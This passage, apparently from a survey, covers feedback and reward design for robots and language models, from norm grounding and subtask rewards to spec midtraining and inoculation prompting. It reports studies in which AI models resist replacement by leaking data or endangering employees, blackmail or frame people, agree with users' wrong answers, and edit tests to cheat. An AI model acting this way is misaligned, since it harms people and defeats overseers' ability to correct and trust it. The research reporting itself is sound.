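The norm learner's perfect record also depends on every action succeeding. If a gust of wind pushed the dog into a flowerbed that no demonstrator had entered, the learner would have no permitted action there.

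### Has the difficulty moved into the grounding?

Even if all these results hold, a sceptic can object that the hard part is deciding what counts as paying, being late or eating a person. If the designer grounded "pay" in waving at the register, Robby would earn full reward for waving. Tomic and colleagues assume that their groundings are suitable and don't test unsuitable ones. In the factory experiment, the same norms worked when "pay" meant putting down a box, which shows how little information about paying the system contains.

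Other errors in these studies fit the objection. In words, Robby's first norm is to pick up the desired object and no others. But the formula is satisfied as soon as Robby has picked up the batteries once, so it would also allow Robby to pick up a drill. In Neufeld's game, the one ghost eaten despite penalties and supervision was next to the power pellet that turns ghosts blue. Pac-Man ate the pellet and ran into the ghost in the same move, which the supervisor allowed because the ghost wasn't blue yet.

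The taxi that waited for evening is a less clear case. Its designer could have defined "late" to exclude delays the taxi caused itself. Alcaraz's remedy keeps the definitions and changes the agent's priorities, so not every failure needs a better grounding.

Using a reward doesn't avoid the problem either, because an owner who penalises steps onto the flowerbeds still has to decide what counts as a flowerbed. That decision is then hidden in the reward's numbers. Keeping it separate lets the designer change it. Replacing batteries with a drill took one new link in the grounding, while Tomic and colleagues point out that a standard policy would have needed retraining.

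Keeping the parts separate can also make a fault easier to find. In the larger maze, Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. An agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both. An agent trained only on points, with the supervisor blocking forbidden moves, ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones, so the supervisor was applying the permission correctly. The fault was in the penalty-trained agent's features, which counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld gave that agent a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

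The objection is therefore right about where much of the work lies, but wrong that nothing has improved. It is still unclear how much work remains outside a simulation. In all these experiments, the simulator specified exactly which object was the battery and which ghost was blue, whereas a robot in a real shop would have to work this out from its cameras.

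## Giving feedback on steps, subtasks or general rules

An owner who would rather not write norms in logic can still aim feedback better by choosing how long a stretch each judgement covers (its grain) and how general the judged thing is (its level of abstraction). People easily confuse the two, because remarks about a whole walk are often more general than remarks about a single step, but each can vary without the other.

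| Stretch judged | Judged as this behaviour | Judged as a case of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One step | "Good, you went up" | "Good, that step kept you off the beds" |
| From the start to the corner | "Good, up and up again" | "Good, you stayed on the path" |
| The whole walk | "Good, the same walk as yesterday" | "Good, you never touched the beds" |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes the same separation in a classification based on 141 papers. Its "temporal granularity" runs from a single state, through segments and episodes, to the agent's behaviour as a whole. Its "content level" distinguishes feedback on a particular instance from feedback on a feature. For example, rating one of a household robot's actions from 1 to 5 is feedback on an instance, while telling the robot that you like the yellow tablecloth in summer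 is feedback on a feature. The classification adds a meta-level for remarks such as "my eyesight is bad", which help the robot interpret your other feedback but don't describe the norm itself.

### Locating a mistake and naming a rule

Feedback on smaller parts of a task helps an agent find the behaviour being judged. Suppose the dog walks up, right, up, right, crossing the brown centre bed on its second step, and the owner scolds it once at the end. If the dog assumes that exactly one step was wrong, each of the four has a 0.25 probability of being that step. Scolding the dog for the first half of the walk would narrow the fault to two steps, and scolding it for the second step alone would identify the step.

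But this doesn't tell the dog which norm it broke. "Keep to the path" and "keep to grey tiles" both forbid stepping on the brown flowerbed, so the scolding leaves the odds between them at 5 to 3. If the dog understands the word "flowerbed", its owner can tell it which norm is meant by saying "keep off the flowerbeds", even at the end of the walk. The dog still has to work out which of its steps touched a flowerbed and how to get home without touching one.

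In shop experiments by Tomic and colleagues, the robot did better when it perceived general categories such as "goods", and also when it was rewarded for each norm it fulfilled. Combining the two worked best. But the general categories applied to what the robot perceived, not to what an evaluator judged.

### A subtask as one choice

A subtask lets one judgement cover a meaningful stretch of behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers call it an option, and Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018), in *Learning Abstract Options*, give the standard definition of an option o as a triple (I, π, β):

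- I is the set of states where the agent may start the subtask.
- π is the inner policy, which chooses the primitive actions while the subtask lasts.
- β(s) is the probability that the subtask ends in state s.

For the dog's subtask "go by the path", I contains the starting tile, π is up, up, right, right, and β is 1 at the house and 0 elsewhere. If a subtask takes k steps, its reward is

R(o) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

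and Q-learning can treat the whole subtask as a single action:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [R(o) + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here s′ is the state where the subtask ends, and the maximum is over the subtasks available there. Riemer and colleagues also let subtasks contain other subtasks, to any depth, and a longer subtask can end only when all the shorter ones inside it have ended. They argue that learning with primitive actions alone is slow, because the agent has to learn longer sequences before it gets any reward.

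Now suppose the dog can choose between three routes: by the path, across the centre bed, or along the bottom of the yard. It begins with a probability of 0.33 that each is the one its owner wants. The dog takes the path, and the owner praises it at the end for having gone that way. Using the likelihoods from the dog experiments (0.88 if the choice was right and 0.12 if it was wrong), the probability of "by the path" becomes

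0.33 × 0.88 / (0.33 × 0.88 + 0.33 × 0.12 + 0.33 × 0.12) = 0.79

A second round of praise raises it to 0.96. The judgement changes one choice among routes instead of four choices among steps, so the dog needs less feedback. But the owner can't correct part of a route this way. If the inner policy cuts across the corner of a bed, praising the route won't change that step.

Subtasks don't remove positive reward cycles either. Suppose the dog also has a subtask of walking along the path to the door tile and back to the start, and the owner gives it a reward of 1 on the last step because it stayed on the path. With γ at 0.9, repeating this six-step round trip indefinitely gives a return of 0.9⁵ / (1 − 0.9⁶), or 1.26. Going into the house by the path, with the same reward on the last step, gives 0.73, so the owner has to check where each praised subtask ends.

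### Judging rooms instead of movements

A room is a natural unit for feedback in a building. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) studies a simulated robot that must reach a goal without breaking norms about where it may go. People who taught such a robot used both instruction and evaluation, and chose between them based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The learning algorithm treats the norms in a given context as a reward function and looks for the one whose policies are most likely to satisfy the teacher. In a grid world with modelled teachers, a robot that could learn from both instruction and evaluation learned to reach its goal while minimising norm violations.

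The researchers then let teachers judge which rooms were acceptable, rather than how the robot should move through each one. The robot learned faster and performed better. In the related study by Hsiung and colleagues, simulated teachers instead judged individual moves.

Giving feedback on whole rooms instead of individual moves can greatly reduce the number of judgements an evaluator has to make. A building of eight rooms, each with 25 tiles and four possible moves per tile, has 800 moves to judge but only eight rooms. A judgement about a room also covers tiles the robot has never visited. However, the robot must already know where each room begins and ends, and must be able to plan its own movements. A room is too large a unit for a norm such as "keep off the rug", and if a room is off limits only at night, the evaluator has to include that condition in the feedback.

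The gain probably also depends on the size of the task. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives an agent a second, simplified model of its map, in which each state is a whole region. Every method it tested, including plain Q-learning, learned fairly easily on a map with four rooms, but plain Q-learning did not converge in a reasonable time on a map with eight.

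### Letting trainers split up a task

Some tasks don't divide into obvious parts, so the trainer has to find them. In the doctoral thesis *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, Wang (2020) reports that complex tasks can be hard to learn directly from feedback, but that non-experts can break them into simpler ones.

Wang represents the pieces in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. For example, □◇(table ∧ ◇fridge) means that the robot must keep going to the table and then, at some later point, to the fridge. The trainer builds this formula from templates in four steps, so they don't have to wait for the robot to complete the whole patrol by chance before praising it. Each piece of feedback concerns something the trainer can watch and judge, and the finished formula states a general rule.

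The formula still relies on a grounding that links its terms to real objects and places. In Wang's experiment with a real robot, the trainer and the robot shared five place names. The "table" was actually a kitchen island, which causes no trouble as long as both use the name for the same object.

### Turning comments into judgements of features

Most people don't teach in formulas, but their ordinary comments often name what they care about. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a learner that takes two things from a comment, how positive it is and which features it refers to. It distinguishes three forms of feedback:

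- Evaluative comments, such as "good job", refer to the features of what the agent just did.
- Imperative comments, such as "you should have gone to the living room", refer to the features of the action the agent should have taken.
- Descriptive comments, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", refer to the features they name.

The learner then assumes that

sentiment = f · w + noise

where f lists the features the comment refers to and w is how much the teacher values each of them. It updates its estimate of w by Bayes' rule.

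In the grey path example, a dog with the settings of Sumers and colleagues' simplest learner starts by valuing "path" and "grey" at 0. "Good dog", with a sentiment of 10, refers to both features and raises each to 9.6. Repeating it will never give the two features different values. "Keeping to the path is good", with the same sentiment, raises "path" to 9.8 and leaves "grey" at 0. Both comments can come at the same moment and cover the same walk, so they differ only in their level of abstraction.

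To collect natural comments, the researchers paired up 208 people. In each pair, a learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who knew what the shapes were worth sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start by describing and switch to evaluating as the learner improved.

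Another 148 people then taught artificial learners. The simplest learner, which used only the explicit content of comments, averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score. A "pragmatic" version, which also drew conclusions from what teachers didn't say, averaged 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, though they could also see their score.

When Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one form of comment at a time, it scored 58.2% with descriptive comments, 50.4% with evaluative ones and 31.7% with imperative ones. This result favours feedback that names features, but colour and shape fully determined the rewards in this game, and the learner had a list of words for each. A norm about politeness would be harder to reduce to such a list.

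The descriptive score also depends heavily on the pragmatic assumptions, since the simplest learner scored only 40.6% with the same form of feedback. The pragmatic learner treated "pink circles", with no evaluative adjective, as praise for pink circles. It also lowered the value of every feature the teacher didn't mention. This works when teachers mention everything that matters, but it could mislead a robot whose owner never mentions a norm because it seems too obvious.

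### Sending a correction to the right part of a robot

A comment can also be about the right thing but reach a part of the agent that can't use it. Many robots have a planner that chooses the next step and a motor policy that turns it into movements. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, the planner issued short instructions in ordinary language, such as "pick up the bag". A person's spoken correction temporarily replaced the planner's instruction and went straight to the motor policy.

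The motor policy could follow corrections such as "move a bit to the left" because its training data included similar ones. Shi and colleagues later retrained only the planner on people's corrections, so the robot learned when to give itself a correction, not how to make a new movement. On long tasks such as packing a bag or making trail mix, success rose from 15% to 50% with live corrections, and from 15% to 45% after retraining.

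*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates corrections by what went wrong. A reasoning agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, watches a simulated robot. The agent rewrites the robot's instruction if the robot is pursuing the wrong goal, or sends a correction such as "push right, slightly" to the module that produces movements if the movement is wrong.

To test movement corrections, the researchers added an unknown, constant offset to every motor command. The robot's success rate fell to 9%, and RoboThink raised it to 87%. With a new random offset for each attempt, RoboThink raised success from 42% to 84%. Adding the same corrections to the ordinary instruction instead lowered success from 42% to 16%. The untrained robot reacted to the extra text but not to its meaning, and moved the same way when the correction was reversed.

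The robot therefore had to learn what corrections mean. Zhang and colleagues trained the movement module on pairs in which the same situation came with different corrections and different correct movements, so the module couldn't infer the movement from the situation alone. The corrections worked best when only this module received them. When the part that predicts how the scene will unfold also received them, the robot was no more successful than without corrections.

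Another test combined both kinds of fault. The request was indirect ("the stove needs to be on now" instead of "turn on the stove"), and in some conditions the motor commands were also offset.

| Help from the reasoning agent | No offset | Constant offset | Random offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 1% | 14% |
| Movement corrections | 57% | 56% | 49% |
| Movement corrections and rewritten instructions | 73% | 81% | 72% |

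Movement corrections repaired most of the damage from the offset but did little for misunderstood requests, which needed a new instruction.

Even a correct instruction can fail if it comes after the robot has started. When the user changed the task partway through, the robot completed the new task in 7% of attempts. It succeeded in 91% when it retraced its movements before following the new instruction. With no offset, the movement channel lowered success from 96% to 89%, because the agent sometimes corrected faults that weren't there. All these results come from simulation, and an AI system wrote the corrections.

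### When reports on each skill help

With a simulator, feedback on the same task can be given at different levels of detail. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such levels using coding agents, which are language models that write and revise a program for controlling a robot arm. After each run, the agent received a report on the whole episode, on every motion, or on every skill, such as locating an object or grasping it. The table shows success on object layouts that the agent had not used for its revisions.

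| Report | Hanging a tool | Packing syringes | Meshing gears | Inserting a USB-C plug | Routing a cable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 3% |
| Per episode | 7% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| Per motion | 45% | 55% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Per skill | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 27% | 52% |

In the tool task, the robot had to hang a wrench, but its program had the wrong position for the wrench's ring. The error became apparent only when the robot missed at the end. An agent that got one report per episode kept rewriting the final reach. Reports on each skill included the perception step's output, so the agent could trace the miss to that step. Reports on each motion were more detailed but left out perception, because perceiving isn't a motion.

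Skill reports led to 50% success at packing syringes, compared with 90% for episode reports. A syringe lying across the opening of its container shows what went wrong, so the agent didn't need a history of the run. For gears, motion reports did slightly better than skill reports, but each run tested only ten new layouts, so the difference could be due to chance.

The 90% success rate on the tool task depended on how the reports described the scene as well as on their grain. When the reports gave positions in workspace coordinates, success was 25%. Giving the same positions relative to the objects raised it to 63%, and marking the functional parts of the tools raised it to 90%. The agent could in principle have calculated the relative positions itself, but it often failed to.

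Good feedback also helps some learners more than others. With full reports on all five tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 45% to 74% over two rounds of revision, while GPT-6 Astra went from 43% to 48%. Diagnosis was a large part of the difficulty, as in the LEAF experiments on hidden traps. These reports came from a simulator with exact data on the scene, but a person watching the robot might not notice that its estimate of the ring was wrong.

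### Rewarding answers, reasoning steps and segments

Feedback on a language model's reasoning can also be given at different levels of detail. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. A segment reward scores a longer stretch, such as a hundred tokens or several steps.

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Training therefore reinforces both mistakes when two cancel out in a correct answer, and it discourages the sound steps in an answer that goes wrong only in its last line.

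To assign credit more finely, a developer can stop an answer after each step, let the model finish it many times and count how often it succeeds. Call this success rate V. A step's credit is V after the step minus V before it:

| Point in the answer | V | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.5 | – |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| After step 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| After step 3, a wrong final answer | 0 | −0.1 |

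The second step gets most of the blame. The credits add up to the final result minus the starting value, as in potential-based shaping, so the model gains nothing by adding steps. A judge that gave 1 for every correct step would reward a ten-line proof more than an equally good three-line proof, and the model could learn to restate the obvious.

This method gives feedback on each step but scores the step by whether it leads to the right answer, so an invalid step that happens to help still gets positive credit. To teach an agent that each step must follow from the ones before, someone has to judge the steps by that rule.

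Early comparisons support this distinction. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that rewarding final answers and rewarding steps led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school mathematics problems. But to get correct reasoning as well, they needed feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a reward model trained on judgements of steps picked a correct solution from a large set for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The experiment did not test what a model would learn from either reward model's scores.

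Results from 2025 show that outcome rewards can greatly improve a model's performance when a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for the required format, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but abandoned that approach. It reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and that using a learned judge of steps led to reward hacking.

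Segments avoid some of these difficulties, because a developer can estimate V at a few points without defining a reasoning step. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) reports accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points higher than two standard methods, including GRPO, on school mathematics problems. On harder problems with a limited answer length, the method gained 7 to 11 points over GRPO. With ten completions per estimate, estimating V at every token of a thousand-token answer would take 10,000 completions. Estimating it once per hundred-token segment would take about 100.

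Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison also favours feedback at an intermediate level of detail for language models that act as agents. The agents had 52% success with skill reports and 25% with episode reports. However, they used the reports to rewrite a program, so the result may not carry over to training a model with rewards.

### Choosing a grain and a level

Whether to give feedback on individual steps or whole subtasks depends mainly on where a mistake becomes visible. How general the feedback should be depends mainly on how much the agent has to work out for itself.

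| Feedback on | Works best when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| A single step | The evaluator can judge the step immediately, and the learner doesn't simply add up praise | The step matters only for what it leads to |
| A subtask | Its boundaries match real decisions, and the agent can already carry it out | The fault lies inside the subtask, or the subtask ends where it began |
| A whole episode | A reliable check exists, or the final state shows the cause | An early mistake shows only at the end |
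| A feature or a general rule | The agent understands the terms and can plan | The grounding is wrong, or the agent lacks the skill |

Ho, Griffiths, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors compared two levels at which language can guide an agent. Instructions give it information about the desired policy, while descriptions give it information about the reward function. Instructions work better for an agent under close direction, and descriptions work better for one that will have to act independently.

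An owner who walks beside the dog every day can therefore keep saying "up" and "right". If the dog will be alone in a yard with new flowerbeds, it needs to learn what flowerbeds are and that it must keep off them. An evaluator can also combine both kinds of feedback by naming the rule and pointing to the step that broke it. For the dog on the centre bed, saying "not on the flowerbeds" as it takes the second step identifies both the mistake and the norm.

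## Telling a language model what the rewarded behaviour stands for

A dog may learn the word "flowerbed", but its owner can't explain to it why the beds matter. A language model can use such an explanation because it has learned from a vast amount of text about rules and the reasons for them. Its developers can therefore keep the trained behaviour the same but change what the model takes it to mean, either by teaching the model the reasons for the behaviour or by changing the prompt that accompanies it during training. Much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but several experiments also used rewards.

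### Reasons before examples

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, known as a constitution or model specification. Developers commonly teach such a document by fine-tuning a model on conversations in which the assistant complies with it. But the same conversations can fit several norms, just as the dog's walks fitted both "keep to the path" and "keep to grey tiles". Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, therefore add a stage in the middle:

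1. The model learns to predict ordinary text, as in any pretraining.
2. It trains on a varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the specification, covering both what the model should do and why.
3. It trains on conversations in which the assistant behaves as the specification requires.

Li and colleagues used a trivial behaviour to test whether the second stage affects what a model learns from the third. They collected conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, because they value American culture, or simply because they like those cheeses. One specification explained the preferences by affordability and another by American values. The researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specifications,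 and then trained both on the same cheese conversations.

The first model then preferred the more affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects.

The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so only the documents can change the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with even odds and that the documents are nine times as likely if the assistant cares about affordability. The odds become 9 to 1 and stay there, however many cheese conversations follow. But this account is incomplete, because models trained on only the documents showed the value less in new subjects than models also trained on the conversations. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns the principle from the documents and learns to act on it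 from the conversations.

### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The training conversations were single chat exchanges without emails or tools.

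| Model | Harmful actions before training | After conversations that include reasoning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of conversation. With the largest number of conversations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether they still helped.

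Li and colleagues compared three versions of a specification that shared the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both the explanations and the subrules lowered the rate of harmful actions, but the explanations did more to prevent the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

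### Practising on the test or learning to give advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce similar failures in Anthropic's models. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations and kept only those in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%.

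They then generated new answers to temptations of the same kind, with extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted as before, but more often explained its ethical reasons. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. Both kinds of transcript demonstrated the same choice, so the improvement came from the way the assistant explained it. (These explanations were part of the visible answers, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.)

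Models that rarely misbehaved on these tests didn't necessarily behave better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on situations close to the tests did not reduce misalignment on a held-out automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

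In another set of transcripts, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the tests as training on the 85 million tokens of temptations, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audit. In the last step of preparing the transcripts, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. So the quality of the reasoning in the transcripts mattered a great deal, not only their subject.

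Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reward training on tasks that taught harmlessness. The researchers don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when the rewards encourage it.

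### Repeating the method elsewhere

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods for Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits, then generated documents describing a world in which Gemini has them and chats in which the assistant displays them. It evaluated the model with four tests that differed from the training chats. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In another, an auditor tried to pressure the model into violating a trait, adapting its approach over five turns.

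Fine-tuning on the chats helped on all four tests, with gains ranging from small to large. Midtraining on the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats, but the team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's other abilities. They suspect that starting from a model with no chat training and explaining how the traits trade off against one another both helped, though they didn't test these changes separately.

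The model could also learn the wrong lesson from the chats. In an early attempt, the researchers wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but so many contained a question that the model asked for clarification even when asked what 1 + 1 is. The researchers later used a language model to search the whole dataset for patterns that recurred too often, which they would not have found by reading one example at a time.

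OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared two copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and the other on as many documents about systems that behave badly. After training in reasoning, the two copies differed on questions close to the documents. But in realistic agent tasks, they and a third copy that had read neither set did equally well on average.

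This doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because the documents described fictional AI systems rather than the model's own specification, and the model wasn't then trained on conversations that taught it to apply what it had read. Training can also produce broad improvement without explanations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits directly in realistic scenarios and found gains that extended beyond the subjects used in training.

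### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

A developer can also change what a behaviour means by changing the request that comes before it. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for an unwanted behaviour during training and leaves the request out afterwards, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate this with a harmless example. They took short mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model that trains on these answers learns both habits. Suppose the developer wants only the capitals:

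- Prompt during training: "You always speak in Spanish." The answer is in Spanish and in capitals.
- Prompt afterwards: the same kind of question without that sentence.

GPT-4.1 trained this way answered new questions in English, often still in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model speaks Spanish with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. Each Spanish example in fine-tuning pushes θ upwards in proportion to 1 − p. If the prompt raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the model learns little about speaking Spanish. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model learns them as usual.

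An experiment with an invented association supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on four faults: code that passes only the visible tests, a false shortcut in rating restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and toxic replies. They recommend trying several prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the fault. In four of five cases, prompts that brought out the fault more strongly also tended to work better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method can still be sensitive to wording. "Behave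 as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but the effect was much weaker when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

Researchers disagree about why this works. The original idea was that the instructions should match what training reinforces, so that the model is still doing as it is told. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, someone who had worked on the project said instead that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so training no longer strengthens the bad tendency. If that is right, a prompt that explains why the behaviour is acceptable may do little unless it also changes what the model does.

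### Writing under one prompt and learning under another

In reward training, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that asks for a fault also produces more of it. Recontextualization avoids this by using different prompts for writing and learning. According to Africa and Holmes, it generates answers under prompts that discourage the fault and then trains on them under prompts that permit it. For example, suppose a faulty grader gives extra points for capital letters:

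| Method | Prompt when the model writes | Prompt when it learns from the answer | Prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | "Answer the question." | "Answer the question." | "Answer the question." |
| Inoculation | "Answer the question in capitals." | "Answer the question in capitals." | "Answer the question." |
| Recontextualization | "Answer the question without capitals." | "Answer the question. Capitals are fine." | "Answer the question." |

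With recontextualization, the model should write in capitals less often. When it uses capitals anyway and gets the extra points, it learns to use them where the prompt permits them, rather than to ignore an instruction.

But recontextualization trains the model on answers it wrote under a different prompt. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, thinks this affects which prompts work. Prompts that give general permission to exploit the grader have worked well when the model writes and learns under the same prompt. Fine-tuning on fixed answers has needed prompts that describe the particular fault, and Mallen expects recontextualization to need them too. If so, the developer must know in advance how the model will misbehave.

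### Describing the evaluator

A prompt can describe the flawed evaluator who rewards a fault, instead of asking for the fault itself. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add such a description to every training example and afterwards replace it with a description of a better evaluator.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. A number s, between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, set how much the evaluator rewarded agreement:

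| | Model agrees with the user | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

When s is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than correcting it. If the values of s are spread evenly, agreeing with wrong answers earns 1 on average, the same as correcting them, so the reward doesn't push a model that isn't told s to stop agreeing. A model that is told s can learn to correct the user when the evaluator is hard to sway. After training, Harris and colleagues described to the model an evaluator whom nobody could sway, a level of s that had not appeared in training.

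The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions and 47.6% after training with shuffled ones. The result with shuffled descriptions shows that extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. But results varied greatly between runs: in six of nine, the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before. The rewards also favoured honesty whenever s was below 1, so the model didn't have to work out what a good evaluator wants from bad feedback alone.

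The other experiment was harder in this respect, because every training article had a political slant. The descriptions named the slant during training, and the test asked for an unbiased article. Even-handedness was 49.8% without descriptions, 64.8% with them and 49.4% with shuffled descriptions. The descriptions made up only part of the loss in even-handedness from training on slanted articles, since the original model scored 82.0%, although it also refused more often.

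### A prompt that nobody else can type

If inoculation ties a fault to a sentence, a user who types that sentence can bring the fault back. Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences of a similar form can also trigger the fault, even if they mean the opposite. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore add training examples that lack the fault and have other prompts. For example, if the fault is writing in capitals, the faulty examples have the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS", and the clean ones have neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts. The model can then learn to associate capitals with only the first prompt.

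Africa and Holmes go further by replacing the sentence with a new token that isn't in the model's vocabulary:

1. They train only the numbers that represent the new token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the fault. The rest of the model stays fixed.
2. They fine-tune the model with the token as the whole prompt for the faulty examples, and add clean examples with other prompts.
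3. They remove the token before anyone uses the model.

The researchers tried this on three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. One task mixed reckless advice about extreme sports with historical background that the model was supposed to keep providing. After inoculation with an English sentence and clean examples, typing that sentence or a close variant made Qwen give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time. With the new token, it did so 0.1% of the time. Qwen and Gemma provided historical background about as often as before or more often, but OLMo provided it less often on the main tasks.

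The method did not work for every fault. When no prompt asked for agreement, Qwen trained this way accepted 27.4% of users' wrong answers, compared with 17.7% after inoculation in English and 29.8% without inoculation. The method also failed to contain harassment. Even where it worked, the fault remained in the model and returned when the researchers put the token back.

Inoculation may generally be a poor way to keep a model from agreeing with wrong answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* points out that the model must not only stop agreeing but also give the correct answer. On a redesigned version of the arithmetic task, inoculation rarely led the model to genuinely correct the wrong answer.

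### When the reward keeps paying for the exploit

A developer may use inoculation in reward training to stop the model from exploiting the grader, or only to stop that habit from spreading to other behaviour. Kohonen argues that inoculation suits the second aim and should not be used for the first.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that separates solving a problem from exploiting its grader. The model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. It writes its solution in one file and the test is in another, but it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 only if the solution is correct under the original rules.

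The researchers prepared models for this task using 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these involved cheating. Without this preparation, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reward training. With it, several more did, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which cheated in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. The share of that model's passing solutions that exploited visible tests in a separate programming benchmark also rose from 3% to 38%.

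Khalifa and colleagues then compared several remedies on this model:

| Remedy | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid editing the test, in strict terms | Suppressed | Fall to zero |
| Forbid it in milder terms | Suppressed | Settle near 40% |
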